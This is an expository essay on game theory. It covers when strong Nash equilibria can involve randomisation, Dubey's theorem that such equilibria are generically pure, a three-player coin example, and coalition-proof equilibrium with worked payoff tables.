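For games with two actions each, the straight line follows almost at once. Call the payoff pair in the top left cell $z$. The top row averages to (0, 0), so the top right cell must be a negative multiple of $z$. The same is true of the bottom left cell, because of the left column, and the bottom right cell must then be a positive multiple:

| | Left | Right |
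|---|---|---|
| **Top** | $z$ | $-\dfrac{q_1}{q_2}\,z$ |
| **Bottom** | $-\dfrac{p_1}{p_2}\,z$ | $\dfrac{p_1 q_1}{p_2 q_2}\,z$ |

All four points are on a line through the origin, and the points for diagonally opposite cells are on the same side of the origin. Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2013) prove this case differently in *On the complexity of strong Nash equilibrium*. They treat the four points as the corners of a parallelogram and use efficiency to show that it must be flat. They also explain why the order of the points on the line matters. For example, if the row player preferred both top cells to the cells below them, Top would always be the better action and the row player would not randomise.

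In larger games, zero averages are not enough to put the points in a row on a line through the origin, because three points could form a triangle around it. But then both players could gain. If the row player sticks to that row, the column player can reach any point of the triangle by mixing the columns. Since the origin is strictly inside the triangle, so are some points slightly above and to the right of it, and these are better for both players. The same argument works for any number of columns, so the points in each row must be on a line through the origin, as must the points in each column.

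The points in a row average to zero with positive weights, so unless they are all at the origin, some lie on each side of it. The line cannot slope upwards, because then a point on it above the origin would be better for both players.

It remains to show that different rows share the same line. Suppose rows $r$ and $s$ are on different lines, with the line of $r$ less steep. If both rows had a non-zero point in the same column, that column's points would not all be on one line through the origin. So wherever one of the rows has a non-zero point, the other has (0, 0). Row $r$ has a point to the right of the origin, in some column $h$, and row $s$ has a point above the origin, in some column $k$. For example:

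| | $h$ | $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| **$r$** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **$s$** | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |

If each player chooses between their two actions with equal probability, each has an expected payoff of ¼, which is more than zero. Whenever the line of $r$ is less steep, part of the segment between the two non-zero points lies above and to the right of the origin. The row player can choose the probabilities of $r$ and $s$ to match a point on that part. If the column player then mixes equally between $h$ and $k$, the players get half of that point's payoffs, which are positive. So the lines must coincide, and all the payoff pairs in the support are on one line.

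In the 2015 preprint, Braggion and colleagues assume without loss of generality, and with little explanation, that the segment passes on the favourable side of the origin. They can assume this because each row has points on both sides, so if one pair of points gives a segment on the wrong side, another pair gives one on the favourable side.

### Strictly competitive games

If the line slopes downwards, the game restricted to the support is strictly competitive, which means that it becomes zero-sum after rescaling one player's payoffs. In the mixing game, subtracting 5 from the column player's payoffs in the four cells of the support turns the pairs (5, 0) and (0, 5) into (5, −5) and (0, 0). If the line had a slope of −2, one would also halve the column player's payoffs. The online essay *zero sum is a misnomer* argues that the line is a more meaningful property than the zero sum, because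 multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number changes the sums but keeps the outcomes on a line of negative slope.

Strictly competitive games are also commonly defined as those in which any change that makes one player better off makes the other worse off. If this definition covers only pure strategies, the payoff pairs need not lie on a line. For example, two players rank outcomes that pay (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5) in opposite orders, but both prefer an even lottery between the first and the last to (1, 1). If the definition also covers mixed strategies, the two definitions are equivalent. Aumann and others had said so, but Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou reported in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009) that they knew of no proof, and gave two. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) trace the observation to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa and prove a more general version.

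If all the outcomes of a game are on a downward-sloping line, every Nash equilibrium is strong, because no change can help both players. If only the outcomes in an equilibrium's support are on such a line, the equilibrium may not be strong. For example, if (C, C) in the mixing game paid each player 3 instead of 1, the half-half profile would still be a Nash equilibrium, because a player who alone switched to C would get nothing. The outcomes in its support would still be on a line. But both players could raise their payoffs from 2.5 to 3 by switching to C together, so the equilibrium would no longer be strong.

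Gatti and colleagues also show that once the game is restricted to the support of a mixed strong equilibrium, the efficient payoffs are the same whether players randomise independently or correlate their choices. When the payoffs in the support lie on a downward-sloping line, this is because every lottery over the support gives expected payoffs on that line.

A shared coin can still help the players if they use it to choose actions outside the equilibrium's support. Suppose each player in the original mixing game has two more actions, D and E, with payoffs of (6, 0) at (D, D), (0, 6) at (E, E) and (0, 0) in the other new cells. By tossing one coin to choose between (D, D) and (E, E), the players can each expect 3 instead of 2.5. With separate coins they would often choose different actions, and no independent deviation gives both more than 2.5. The half-half equilibrium is therefore strong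 under independent randomising but not under correlated randomising, even though the payoffs in its support lie on a line.

### Why almost no games qualify

If we choose a game's payoffs at random, they are very unlikely to line up. Three payoff pairs $(a_1, b_1)$, $(a_2, b_2)$ and $(a_3, b_3)$ are on one line exactly when

$$(a_2 - a_1)(b_3 - b_1) = (a_3 - a_1)(b_2 - b_1).$$

If the first two pairs have different values of $a$, then for any fixed values of the other numbers, only one value of $b_3$ satisfies the equation. A draw from a continuous distribution equals that value with probability zero.

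A support with $k$ rows and $l$ columns has $kl$ payoff pairs. Two of them determine the line, and each of the others must satisfy one equation to lie on it, which gives $kl - 2$ equations. There are two equations if each player mixes two actions, and seven if each mixes three.

If only one player randomises, that player must be indifferent between two cells in the same row or column, so two of that player's payoffs must be exactly equal. This too has probability zero, and the equality is necessary even for an ordinary Nash equilibrium of this kind.

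A three-by-three game has nine blocks formed by choosing two rows and two columns, and 18 possible ties between two payoffs of the same player in the same row or column. A strong equilibrium in which at least one player randomises can exist only if the payoff pairs in one of the nine blocks lie on a line or one of the 18 ties holds. Each of these 27 conditions has probability zero, so the probability that at least one holds is also zero. The same argument works for any number of actions, because the number of conditions is always finite. So among two-player games with a given number of actions, those with such an equilibrium have measure zero.

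Ordinary mixed equilibria are much more common because they satisfy fewer equations. Suppose each player mixes $k$ actions. The row player's $k$ probabilities must sum to 1, so $k - 1$ of them are free, and making the column player indifferent takes $k - 1$ equations. There are as many equations as unknowns, so after a small change in the payoffs there is usually a new solution close to the old one. In a strong equilibrium with a downward-sloping line, the row player's probabilities must also make the row player's own expected payoff the same in every column, which adds another $k - 1$ equations and no new unknowns.

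Braggion and colleagues acknowledge that Pradeep Dubey had already shown in 1986 that strong equilibria are generically in pure strategies. For two players, their theorem also describes the exceptions, and it leads to an algorithm that searches for mixed equilibria only when some of the payoff pairs lie on a straight line.

The exceptions have measure zero but can still occur in practice, because the payoffs of real games are not random draws. When two people bet against each other or divide a fixed sum of money, and each cares only about their own expected winnings, the outcomes lie on a line by construction. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game is strong, including the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies. The measure-zero result applies to games in which the two players' payoffs can vary independently.

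### Changing one payoff from 5 to 5.4

A small change in one payoff can destroy a mixed strong equilibrium. In the mixing game, it is enough to raise the row player's payoff at (A, A) from 5 to 5.4 and keep everything else the same.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5.4, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game still has an equilibrium in which both players mix A and B. The row player still chooses each with probability one half, because the column player's payoffs have not changed. But the column player must now choose A less often to keep the row player indifferent. If the column player chooses A with probability $q$, the row player expects $5.4q$ from A and $5(1 - q)$ from B. These are equal when $q = 5/10.4$, or about 0.481. The expected payoffs are about 2.596 for the row player and 2.5 for the column player.

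At this equilibrium the row player doesn't care which of A and B to choose, but the column player does. The column player expects about 2.596 when the row player chooses A and only 2.404 when the row player chooses B. So the row player can do the column player a favour by always choosing A, and the column player can return part of it by choosing A slightly more often. If the column player chooses A with probability 0.49 and B with probability 0.51, the payoffs are

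$$5.4 \times 0.49 = 2.646 \quad \text{and} \quad 5 \times 0.51 = 2.55.$$

Both players gain, so the equilibrium is not strong. Any probability between about 0.481 and 0.5 would also work.

The game has two other Nash equilibria, as it did before the change, and neither of them is strong.

| Nash equilibrium | Payoffs | A joint deviation that helps both | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mix A and B | 2.596, 2.5 | Row plays A, column mixes A and B 0.49 to 0.51 | 2.646, 2.55 |
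| Both mix all three actions | 0.722, 0.714 | Both play C | 1, 1 |
| Both play C | 1, 1 | Each mixes A and B equally | 2.6, 2.5 |

A strong equilibrium would have to be one of these three, so the new game has none.

A smaller change has the same effect. Suppose the payoff at (A, A) is $5 + \delta$ for a small positive $\delta$. The equilibrium value of $q$ is then $5/(10 + \delta)$, which is below one half, so the same deviation is possible. If $\delta$ is negative, $q$ is above one half, and the players can both gain if the row player always chooses B and the column player chooses A slightly less often.

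However, the players have little to gain when the change is small. With a payoff of 5.4, no joint deviation gives both players more than 0.05 above the mixed equilibrium, even if they share a coin. For small positive $\delta$, the most that both can gain is roughly $\delta/8$ each. A mixed equilibrium can therefore stop being strong but remain almost as hard to upset. If arranging a joint deviation takes any effort, the players may not bother.

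### Pure strong equilibria can survive small changes

Pure strong equilibria are often less fragile. In the game from the first section in which the players earn something only if they choose the same action, the payoffs at (C, C) are (2, 3), and the column player gets at most 2 in any other cell. If every payoff in the table changes by less than 0.5, up or down, the column player still gets more than 2.5 at (C, C) and less than 2.5 in every other cell. The column player therefore loses from every joint deviation, with or without a shared coin. The row player gets more than 1.5 at (C, C) and less than 0.5 after deviating alone, so (C, C) is still a strong equilibrium.

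Some pure strong equilibria lack this margin. In the same game, (B, B), with payoffs (2, 2), is also strong. But if the row player's payoff at (C, C) rises from 2 to 2.01, both players gain by moving from (B, B) to (C, C).

The absence of a strong equilibrium can also survive small changes in payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if each payoff changes by less than 0.5, defection is still the better action for each player, and both players still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. So neither having a strong equilibrium nor lacking one is a rare coincidence among two-player games.

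For almost all two-player games, then, a search for strong equilibria needs to cover only the cells of the payoff table. Each cell must still be tested against deviations to mixed strategies, and (C, C) in the mixing game fails this test.

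## Strong equilibria with randomisation among three or more players

With three or more players, as with two, a game with randomly drawn payoffs has probability zero of having a strong equilibrium in which any player randomises. However, the payoffs in the support of such an equilibrium need not lie on a straight line, as they must with two players. Some outcomes in the support can give every player less than their expected payoff.

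### Dubey's theorem

Dubey (1978), in *Finiteness and Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, proved the first version of this result. Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, rewrote the argument, and a journal published it three years later as Dubey (1986). Once we fix the number of players and actions, a finite game is just a list of payoffs. For almost every such list, the theorem has three parts:

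- The game has finitely many Nash equilibria.
- If a Nash equilibrium is efficient for the group of all players, at least one player uses a pure strategy.
- If a Nash equilibrium is strong, every player uses a pure strategy.

"Almost every" here means an open dense set of games. A game in the set stays in it after any small enough change in payoffs, and an arbitrarily small change can bring any other game into it. An open dense set can in general leave out a set of positive probability, but this one does not, because polynomial equations and inequalities describe the exceptional games. Braggion and colleagues point out that the usual mathematical notions of "negligible" are equivalent for sets described this way.

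Efficiency for the whole group forces only one player to use a pure strategy, as the following example shows. Players 1 and 2 each choose to yield or push.

| | Yield | Push |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Push** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 3 has to pay players 1 and 2 whatever they receive. Player 3 can also burn 10 of each player's coins, including their own, but never wants to. In one Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 each yield with probability ½ and expect 2, while player 3 expects −4. The three payoffs add up to zero, or to less if player 3 burns coins, so no deviation can help all three players. Small changes in the payoffs don't alter this, because players 1 and 2 both gain only if both yield more often, and player 3 then loses. But the equilibrium is not strong, because players 1 and 2 can raise their payoffs to 3 each by both yielding for certain.

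Dubey uses "strong" for what later papers call super strong, meaning that no coalition can deviate in a way that helps some of its members and harms none. As stated, the theorem therefore does not cover mixed equilibria that are strong but not super strong. However, the proof also applies to them, because it uses only a first-order condition that every weakly efficient profile satisfies.

### One equation too many

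The idea of the proof is easiest to see with three players who have two actions each. Suppose that all three randomise. Write $d_{ij}$ for the rate at which player $i$'s expected payoff changes as player $j$ becomes more likely to choose their first action. At a Nash equilibrium each player is indifferent between their own two actions, so

$$d_{11} = d_{22} = d_{33} = 0.$$

These are three equations in three unknowns, the players' probabilities. They usually have only finitely many solutions, which leaves no freedom to satisfy further conditions.

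Efficiency adds another requirement. As in the two-player proof, there must be weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$, not all zero, with

$$\lambda_1 d_{1j} + \lambda_2 d_{2j} + \lambda_3 d_{3j} = 0 \quad \text{for } j = 1, 2, 3.$$

Since $d_{11}$, $d_{22}$ and $d_{33}$ are zero, suitable weights can exist only if

$$d_{12}\,d_{23}\,d_{31} + d_{13}\,d_{21}\,d_{32} = 0.$$

This is a fourth equation, and there are only three unknowns. Dubey uses a transversality theorem from differential topology to prove that almost no game satisfies all the equations at once. The theorem applies because adjusting the payoffs can move each $d_{ij}$ separately, so nothing in the structure of a game forces the fourth equation to hold. (Dubey's appendix describes the condition on the weights as equivalent to efficiency. In fact it is only necessary, but the proof needs no more than that.)

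If some players use pure strategies, the same argument applies to the coalition of those who randomise. If two or more players randomise, their coalition can almost always gain, so the equilibrium isn't strong. If only one player randomises, two of that player's payoffs must be exactly equal, as in two-player games. Almost no games have such ties, so in almost all games every strong equilibrium uses only pure strategies.

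Dubey also gives a geometric example, credited to J. D. Rogawski, in which the players choose numbers instead of mixed strategies. Player 1 chooses the horizontal coordinate of a point in the unit square, and player 2 chooses the vertical one. Each loses the squared distance from that point to their own favourite point, so each does best by choosing their own favourite coordinate. If the favourite points are (0.2, 0.3) for player 1 and (0.8, 0.9) for player 2, the equilibrium is (0.2, 0.9), where each loses 0.36, but each would lose only 0.18 at (0.5, 0.6).

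When both favourites are inside the square, the efficient points are those on the segment between them. The equilibrium is on that segment only if the favourites share a coordinate, and a small change is enough to make their coordinates differ. But if both favourites are to the left of the square, player 1 chooses 0, the lowest number available. The equilibrium is then efficient and remains so after small changes. A pure strategy is likewise an endpoint, since a player cannot choose an action with probability greater than 1.

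Since strong equilibria are almost always pure, the probability that a random game has one cannot exceed the probability that it has a pure Nash equilibrium. Dubey suspected that the probability of a strong equilibrium was much smaller, but did not calculate it.

### Pairs are enough

Dubey's proof uses the coalition of all the players who randomise, which may be large. Braggion and colleagues showed in 2020 that a coalition of two is enough. Outside a set of games of measure zero, whenever anyone randomises in a Nash equilibrium, some two players could both gain by deviating together. This result is more damaging to mixed equilibria, because two people can agree privately more easily than a large group can.

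The proof builds on the two-player case. Suppose again that three players have two actions each and all randomise. If we hold player 2's mixed strategy fixed, players 1 and 3 face a two-player game, and their equilibrium in it must be strong. As in any two-player mixed strong equilibrium, neither player's choice affects the other's expected payoff, unless one of them gets the same payoff in every cell. The same is true of players 2 and 3 if we hold player 1's strategy fixed.

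If we set the exception aside for now, player 3's choice makes no difference to player 1 or player 2, and by the indifference principle it makes no difference to player 3 either. This gives three equations, one for each player, equating the player's expected payoff from player 3's first action with that from the second. Player 3's probabilities do not appear in these equations, so the only two unknowns are the probabilities used by players 1 and 2.

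The 2015 preprint counts dimensions instead. The game has eight cells with three payoffs each, so it is a point in a 24-dimensional space. For each of player 3's two actions, each of the three players must get a certain expected payoff, which makes six equations. The unknowns are two probabilities and the three expected payoffs. The games that satisfy the equations therefore form a set of dimension at most

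$$24 - 6 + 2 + 3 = 23.$$

A 23-dimensional set has no volume in a 24-dimensional space, just as a flat surface has no volume in a room.

Counting equations and unknowns works for any number $n$ of players who all randomise. Take the player with the most actions in their support, and let $s$ be the number of those actions. Each of the $n$ players must get the same expected payoff whichever of the $s$ actions this player uses, which gives $n(s-1)$ equations. The other $n-1$ players each have at most $s-1$ free probabilities, so there are at most $(n-1)(s-1)$ unknowns. The equations therefore outnumber the unknowns by at least $s-1$, which is at least 1.

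The exception is even rarer. For player 3 to get the same expected payoff in all four combinations of player 1's and player 3's actions, given player 2's mixed strategy, three equations must hold. Players 1 and 2 must also be indifferent, which adds two more, so there are five equations in three unknowns. If player 1's payoff is constant instead, player 3's choice still makes no difference to player 1, so the first count applies.

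We can again leave players who use pure strategies out of the count, and as with two players, there are only finitely many supports to consider.

These results depend on letting coalitions randomise. In the earlier two-player game with a payoff of 5.4, no cell gives both players more than their expected payoffs when they mix A and B. That mixed equilibrium is therefore stable against every pure joint deviation, even after small changes in the payoffs. The players can both gain by deviating together, but only if they use a mixed strategy.

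### A game with three coins

Mixed strong equilibria are rare for any number of players, but those with three players can look quite different from those with two. An example from Braggion and colleagues can be described with coins. Three players each show heads (H) or tails (T), and there is a prize of 2. Player 1 wins it if all the coins match. If one coin differs, player 2 wins if it is player 2's, player 3 wins if it is player 1's, and nobody wins if it is player 3's. The columns below give the choices of players 2 and 3, in that order.

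| | H, H | T, H | H, T | T, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: H** | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2 |
| **Player 1: T** | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |

If everyone tosses a fair coin, the eight cells are equally likely. Each player wins in two of them and so has an expected payoff of ½.

To see whether any coalition can do better, write the probabilities of heads as $\tfrac12 + a$, $\tfrac12 + b$ and $\tfrac12 + c$ for players 1, 2 and 3. Player 1 wins if all the coins show heads or all show tails, so player 1's expected payoff is

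$$2\left(\tfrac12+a\right)\left(\tfrac12+b\right)\left(\tfrac12+c\right) + 2\left(\tfrac12-a\right)\left(\tfrac12-b\right)\left(\tfrac12-c\right) = \tfrac12 + 2(ab+bc+ca).$$

Similar calculations for the other two players give these gains over the fair-coin profile:

| Player | Gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | $2(ab + bc + ca)$ |
| 2 | $2(ca - ab - bc)$ |
| 3 | $2(bc - ab - ca)$ |

If only one player deviates, only one of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is nonzero, so all the products are zero and nobody's payoff changes. If players 1 and 2 deviate together, $c$ is zero and their gains are $2ab$ and $-2ab$, so one gains what the other loses. The same holds for the other two pairs.

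The three players cannot all gain together either. If they did, the sum of any two gains would be positive. The first two gains add up to $4ca$, the first and third to $4bc$, and the last two to $-4ab$, so $ca$ and $bc$ would be positive and $ab$ negative. But if $ca$ and $bc$ are both positive, $a$ and $b$ have the same sign as $c$, which makes $ab$ positive. The fair-coin profile is therefore a strong equilibrium. Braggion and colleagues prove this with a longer calculation involving several cases, and also show that the equilibrium is super strong.

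Nobody wins in two of the eight cells, so the players get (0, 0, 0) a quarter of the time, although each has an expected payoff of ½. This could not happen at a strong equilibrium of a two-player game, because the payoffs in the support lie on a line that does not slope upwards, so no outcome can give both players less than their expected payoffs.

With three players, the straight-line theorem still applies to each pair, but only after averaging over the third player's coin. When player 3 tosses a fair coin, players 1 and 2 face this game:

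| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

This is matching pennies, and its payoffs lie on a line. For example, if players 1 and 2 both show heads, they get either (2, 0) or (0, 0), depending on player 3. These average to (1, 0), which hides the outcome in which nobody wins.

The three players can make it less likely that nobody wins, but not in a way that benefits all of them. If player 3 always shows heads and the other two show heads with probability ¾, the only outcome without a winner is players 1 and 2 both showing tails, which has probability 1/16. The total expected payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.875, but player 1 gets 1.125 of it, while players 2 and 3 drop to 0.375 each. Braggion and colleagues leave open whether some other simple geometric condition could replace the straight line when there are three or more players.

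### What a shared die changes

The fair-coin equilibrium is strong only if the players have to randomise independently, because all three would gain from a correlated deviation. Suppose they roll a die to choose between the outcomes (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) with equal probability. Someone always wins the prize, so each player's expected payoff is ⅔ instead of ½. This calculation is not in the preprint.

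Only two players need to see the die. Player 3 can always show heads while the other two use the die to choose between heads–heads, heads–tails and tails–heads, avoiding tails–tails, the one combination in which nobody wins. But player 3 has to take part, because if player 3 keeps tossing a fair coin, the other two are playing matching pennies, and no signal can help both of them.

In a two-player mixed strong equilibrium, a shared coin can help the players only if they use it to reach actions outside the support. Here all eight cells are in the support, but a shared die still helps because the players can use it to avoid the outcomes in which the prize is wasted.

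The measure-zero results still apply if coalitions can use correlated deviations, since this only makes strong equilibrium harder to satisfy.

### Is the three-coin game generic?

The 2015 preprint describes the three-coin game as "generic", on the grounds that small perturbations can make all eight payoff triples different without changing the result. This description contradicts the preprint's theorem about pairs, which correctly states that games with such an equilibrium have measure zero.

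The game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, which is one sign that it is exceptional, because almost every game has finitely many. Player 2 is indifferent between heads and tails if $c = -a$, and player 3 if $b = a$. Player 1 is indifferent if $b + c = 0$, which follows from the other two conditions. So there is an equilibrium for every value of $a$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, with an expected payoff of $\tfrac12 - 2a^2$ for each player. When $a = \pm\tfrac12$, player 3's coin is always the odd one out and nobody wins, but no player can gain by deviating alone.

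Of the equilibria in which all three players randomise, only the fair-coin one is stable against deviations by pairs. In the equilibrium at $a = 0.2$, for example, the players show heads with probabilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, and each has an expected payoff of 0.42. If players 1 and 2 both lower their probability of heads to 0.6, their expected payoffs rise to 0.44 and 0.48.

Now raise player 1's prize for three heads from 2 to $2 + \varepsilon$ and leave everything else unchanged. Players 2 and 3 are still indifferent only if $c = -a$ and $b = a$. But given those values, player 1 now expects to earn more from heads than from tails by

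$$\varepsilon\left(\tfrac12 + a\right)\left(\tfrac12 - a\right).$$

For positive $\varepsilon$ this is greater than zero whenever $a$ is strictly between −½ and ½, so the three players no longer all randomise in any Nash equilibrium. Checking the other supports shows that the only Nash equilibria that remain are the two pure ones in which nobody wins. Neither is strong, because all three players would be better off tossing fair coins, so the new game has no strong equilibrium, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

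Some carefully chosen changes to the payoffs preserve the equilibrium. Suppose that every player gets an extra 0.1 if the number of heads is odd and loses 0.1 if it is even. The eight payoff triples are then all different. Each player's gain from a deviation changes by the same amount, $0.8abc$, which is zero unless all three deviate. The sums of pairs of gains become $4ca(1 + 0.4b)$, $4bc(1 + 0.4a)$ and $-4ab(1 - 0.4c)$. The expressions in brackets are always positive, so the earlier proof still works. The example therefore does not depend on repeated entries, as the preprint states, but a typical small change in the payoffs would still destroy the equilibrium. In the abstract of the 2020 version, Braggion and colleagues claim only that a dominated outcome may occur with positive probability, which the three-coin game proves.

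As in two-player games, an equilibrium destroyed by a small change in payoffs may still be stable in practice, because deviating gains the players little. If the prize for three heads is 2.01, tossing fair coins is no longer a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 does better by always showing heads. But this gains player 1 only 0.00125. No coalition, even one of all three players, can raise every member's expected payoff by as much as 0.01, as long as the players randomise independently.

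## Coalition-proof equilibrium: counting only deviations that would last

A joint deviation can stop an outcome from being a strong equilibrium even if the deviators would not stick to it. The prisoners' agreement to cooperate is an example, since each of them would then defect. Bernheim and colleagues argued in 1987 that such a deviation is no threat. They considered players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments, so any agreement between them must be self-enforcing, meaning that nobody has a reason to break it. The Nash condition is too weak to ensure this, because a group may still have a plausible deviation that benefits all its members. Aumann's definition is too strict, because it tests the original agreement against every group but does not test the deviations. Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium applies the same test to the deviations as to the original agreement.

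### The recursive definition

The definition is recursive in the number of players, starting with one. Given a profile $x$ and a coalition $S$, it uses the smaller game that the members of $S$ play among themselves while everyone outside $S$ keeps to $x_{-S}$.

- With one player, a strategy is coalition-proof if no other strategy earns more.
- With two players, a profile is self-enforcing if each player's strategy is coalition-proof in the one-player game that remains when the other's strategy is fixed. This is just the Nash condition. The profile is coalition-proof if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing profile gives both players strictly more.
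- With $n$ players, a profile is self-enforcing if, for every coalition $S$ smaller than the whole group, $x_S$ is coalition-proof in the smaller game. It is coalition-proof if, in addition, no other self-enforcing profile gives every player strictly more.

The definition avoids circularity because each step refers only to games with fewer players. Moreno and Wooders proved that it is equivalent to a definition that is easier to use, in which a profile is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. A deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the coalition has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all of that group's members. Deviations by one player are always self-enforcing, since there is no smaller group to undo them.

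### Two players

In a two-player game, a Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof exactly when no other Nash equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof because the game has no other Nash equilibrium. In the first section's coordination game, (A, A) is not coalition-proof, because it pays each player 1 and (B, B), which is also an equilibrium, pays each of them 2. (B, B) is coalition-proof. The column player would prefer (C, C), but the row player would still get 2 there and so would not gain by switching.

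Every finite two-player game has a coalition-proof equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. By Nash's theorem, the game has at least one Nash equilibrium. Payoffs are continuous, so a limit of Nash equilibria is a Nash equilibrium, which means the set of Nash equilibria is closed. Some Nash equilibrium therefore has the highest total payoff. No other Nash equilibrium can give both players more, since its total would then be higher.

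Coalition-proof equilibria in mixed strategies are also much less fragile than strong ones. Raising one payoff in the mixing game from 5 to 5.4 left it with no strong equilibrium, because the players could deviate together, with the row player always choosing A and the column player choosing A slightly more often. But once the row player always chooses A, the column player gets 5 by always choosing B and nothing by choosing A, and so would switch to B, leaving the row player with nothing. The equilibrium in which both mix A and B pays more than the game's other two Nash equilibria, so it is coalition-proof. Matching pennies also keeps a coalition-proof equilibrium after any small change in the payoffs, because it still has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both players randomise. The result that strong equilibria are almost always pure therefore has no counterpart for coalition-proof equilibria.

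### Strong, coalition-proof and efficient

Every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, since a profile that withstands all joint deviations withstands the self-enforcing ones. Every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. A coalition-proof equilibrium need not be strong or efficient, as mutual defection shows. Bernheim and colleagues call their equilibria "efficient self-enforcing agreements", where "efficient" means only that no other self-enforcing agreement is better for everyone.

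With three or more players, a coalition-proof equilibrium can even be worse for everyone than another Nash equilibrium. Suppose three players each choose A or B, with these payoffs:

| Number choosing B | Payoff to each player choosing B | Payoff to each player choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | – |

Everyone choosing A is a Nash equilibrium in which each player gets 3, and everyone choosing B is another in which each gets 1. But if everyone is choosing A, any two players can switch to B together and get 4 each. Neither would then go back to A, because they would get 0, so this deviation is self-enforcing and the equilibrium where everyone chooses A is not coalition-proof.

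The worse equilibrium is coalition-proof. If one player keeps to B, each of the remaining two does better with B than with A, whatever their partner chooses, so no plan for the pair to use A would last. All three would like to move to A together, but two of them would then switch back to B. The game's only other Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses B with probability about 0.26, is not coalition-proof because, as in the better equilibrium, two players can gain by both choosing B. Doing so raises their expected payoffs from about 1.6 to 3.2.

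This result depends on two players being able to plan without the third. In *An experiment on credibility and communication structure*, Grandjean, Mantovani and colleagues (2014) tested a game of this kind, in which a pair could profit by deviating from the equilibrium that was best for everyone. Subjects reached that equilibrium only when all communication was public. As the theory predicts, they failed to reach it when pairs could exchange private messages.

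### A three-player game with no coalition-proof equilibrium

With three players, a coalition-proof equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to exist. Moreno and Wooders take an example from Einy and Peleg that is easiest to describe as a choice of partners. Each player names one of the other two. If two players name each other, they share five coins according to the table below. Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

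| Partners | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Each player has a favourite partner, but that partner would rather be with someone else. Suppose players 1 and 2 name each other and player 3 names player 1. This is a Nash equilibrium because player 1 already has the best partner, nobody else is naming player 2, and player 3 cannot get a partner alone. But players 2 and 3 can agree to name each other, which raises player 2's payoff from 2 to 3 and player 3's from 0 to 2. Player 2 then has the highest possible payoff, and player 3 would get nothing by going back to naming player 1, who is still naming player 2. The deviation is therefore self-enforcing, so the original equilibrium is not coalition-proof.

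To show that every Nash equilibrium fails, including those in mixed strategies, we look at the player with the lowest expected payoff. The three payoffs never add up to more than 5, so this player expects at most 5/3. The players' roles are symmetric, so we can suppose this is player 1. Players 1 and 3 can then agree to name each other for certain.

1. Player 1 gains, because 2 is more than 5/3.
2. Player 3 gains too, by getting 3 for certain. Player 3 could have expected 3 before only by always being player 1's partner, but then player 1 would have been getting 2.
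3. Player 3 does not break the agreement, because 3 is the highest payoff in the game.
4. Player 1 does not break it either. The only alternative is to name player 2, which pays 3 if player 2 names player 1. If that has probability $p$, player 1 would expect $3p$. But player 1 could also have expected $3p$ in the original equilibrium by always naming player 2. Since that would not have been an improvement, $3p$ is at most 5/3, which is less than 2.

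So whatever the equilibrium, two players have a self-enforcing deviation that benefits both of them.

The argument holds even when the players' original choices are not independent, so shared signals don't help. Moreno and Wooders reached this conclusion with linear programming. Liu and colleagues prove non-existence for a still larger class of agreements, in which each player must decide whether to take part before seeing any signal. They therefore look for the agreement that gives coalitions the least to gain.

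The example also shows a weakness of the definition, which allows only members of the deviating coalition to deviate further. After players 2 and 3 have left player 1 without a partner, player 3 would do better to leave player 2 for player 1, who would now accept. Player 2 would then get nothing, compared with 2 in the original partnership. A cautious player 2 might therefore refuse to leave player 1, but the definition does not account for this risk because player 1 is outside the coalition.

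Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, show how repetition can deter a deviation that would not last. In their example, Ann, Bella and Carol choose roommates every month, with the same circular preferences. Living with one's favourite is worth 3, living with the other person 2 and living alone 1. Ann and Bella share a room, although Bella and Carol would both like to leave together. If they do, Ann and Carol share from the next month on, and Bella lives alone. If $\delta$ is the weight Bella puts on the future, leaving is worth $3(1-\delta) + \delta$ to her and staying is worth 2, so she has no reason to leave if $\delta$ is at least ½.

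### Shared signals

In Moreno and Wooders's coin-matching example from the first section, a shared signal does make an agreement possible. If all three coins match, players 1 and 2 each win a penny and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 each lose a penny and player 3 wins two.

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, players 1 and 2 both show one face and player 3 shows the other. Players 1 and 2 can then both switch to player 3's face and win, and neither would switch back because they can't do better. In the third equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin. All the coins match a quarter of the time, so players 1 and 2 each expect to lose half a penny. If they both show heads instead, they match player 3 half the time and break even on average. Neither would then switch to tails, because the coins could never match. So the game has no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium.

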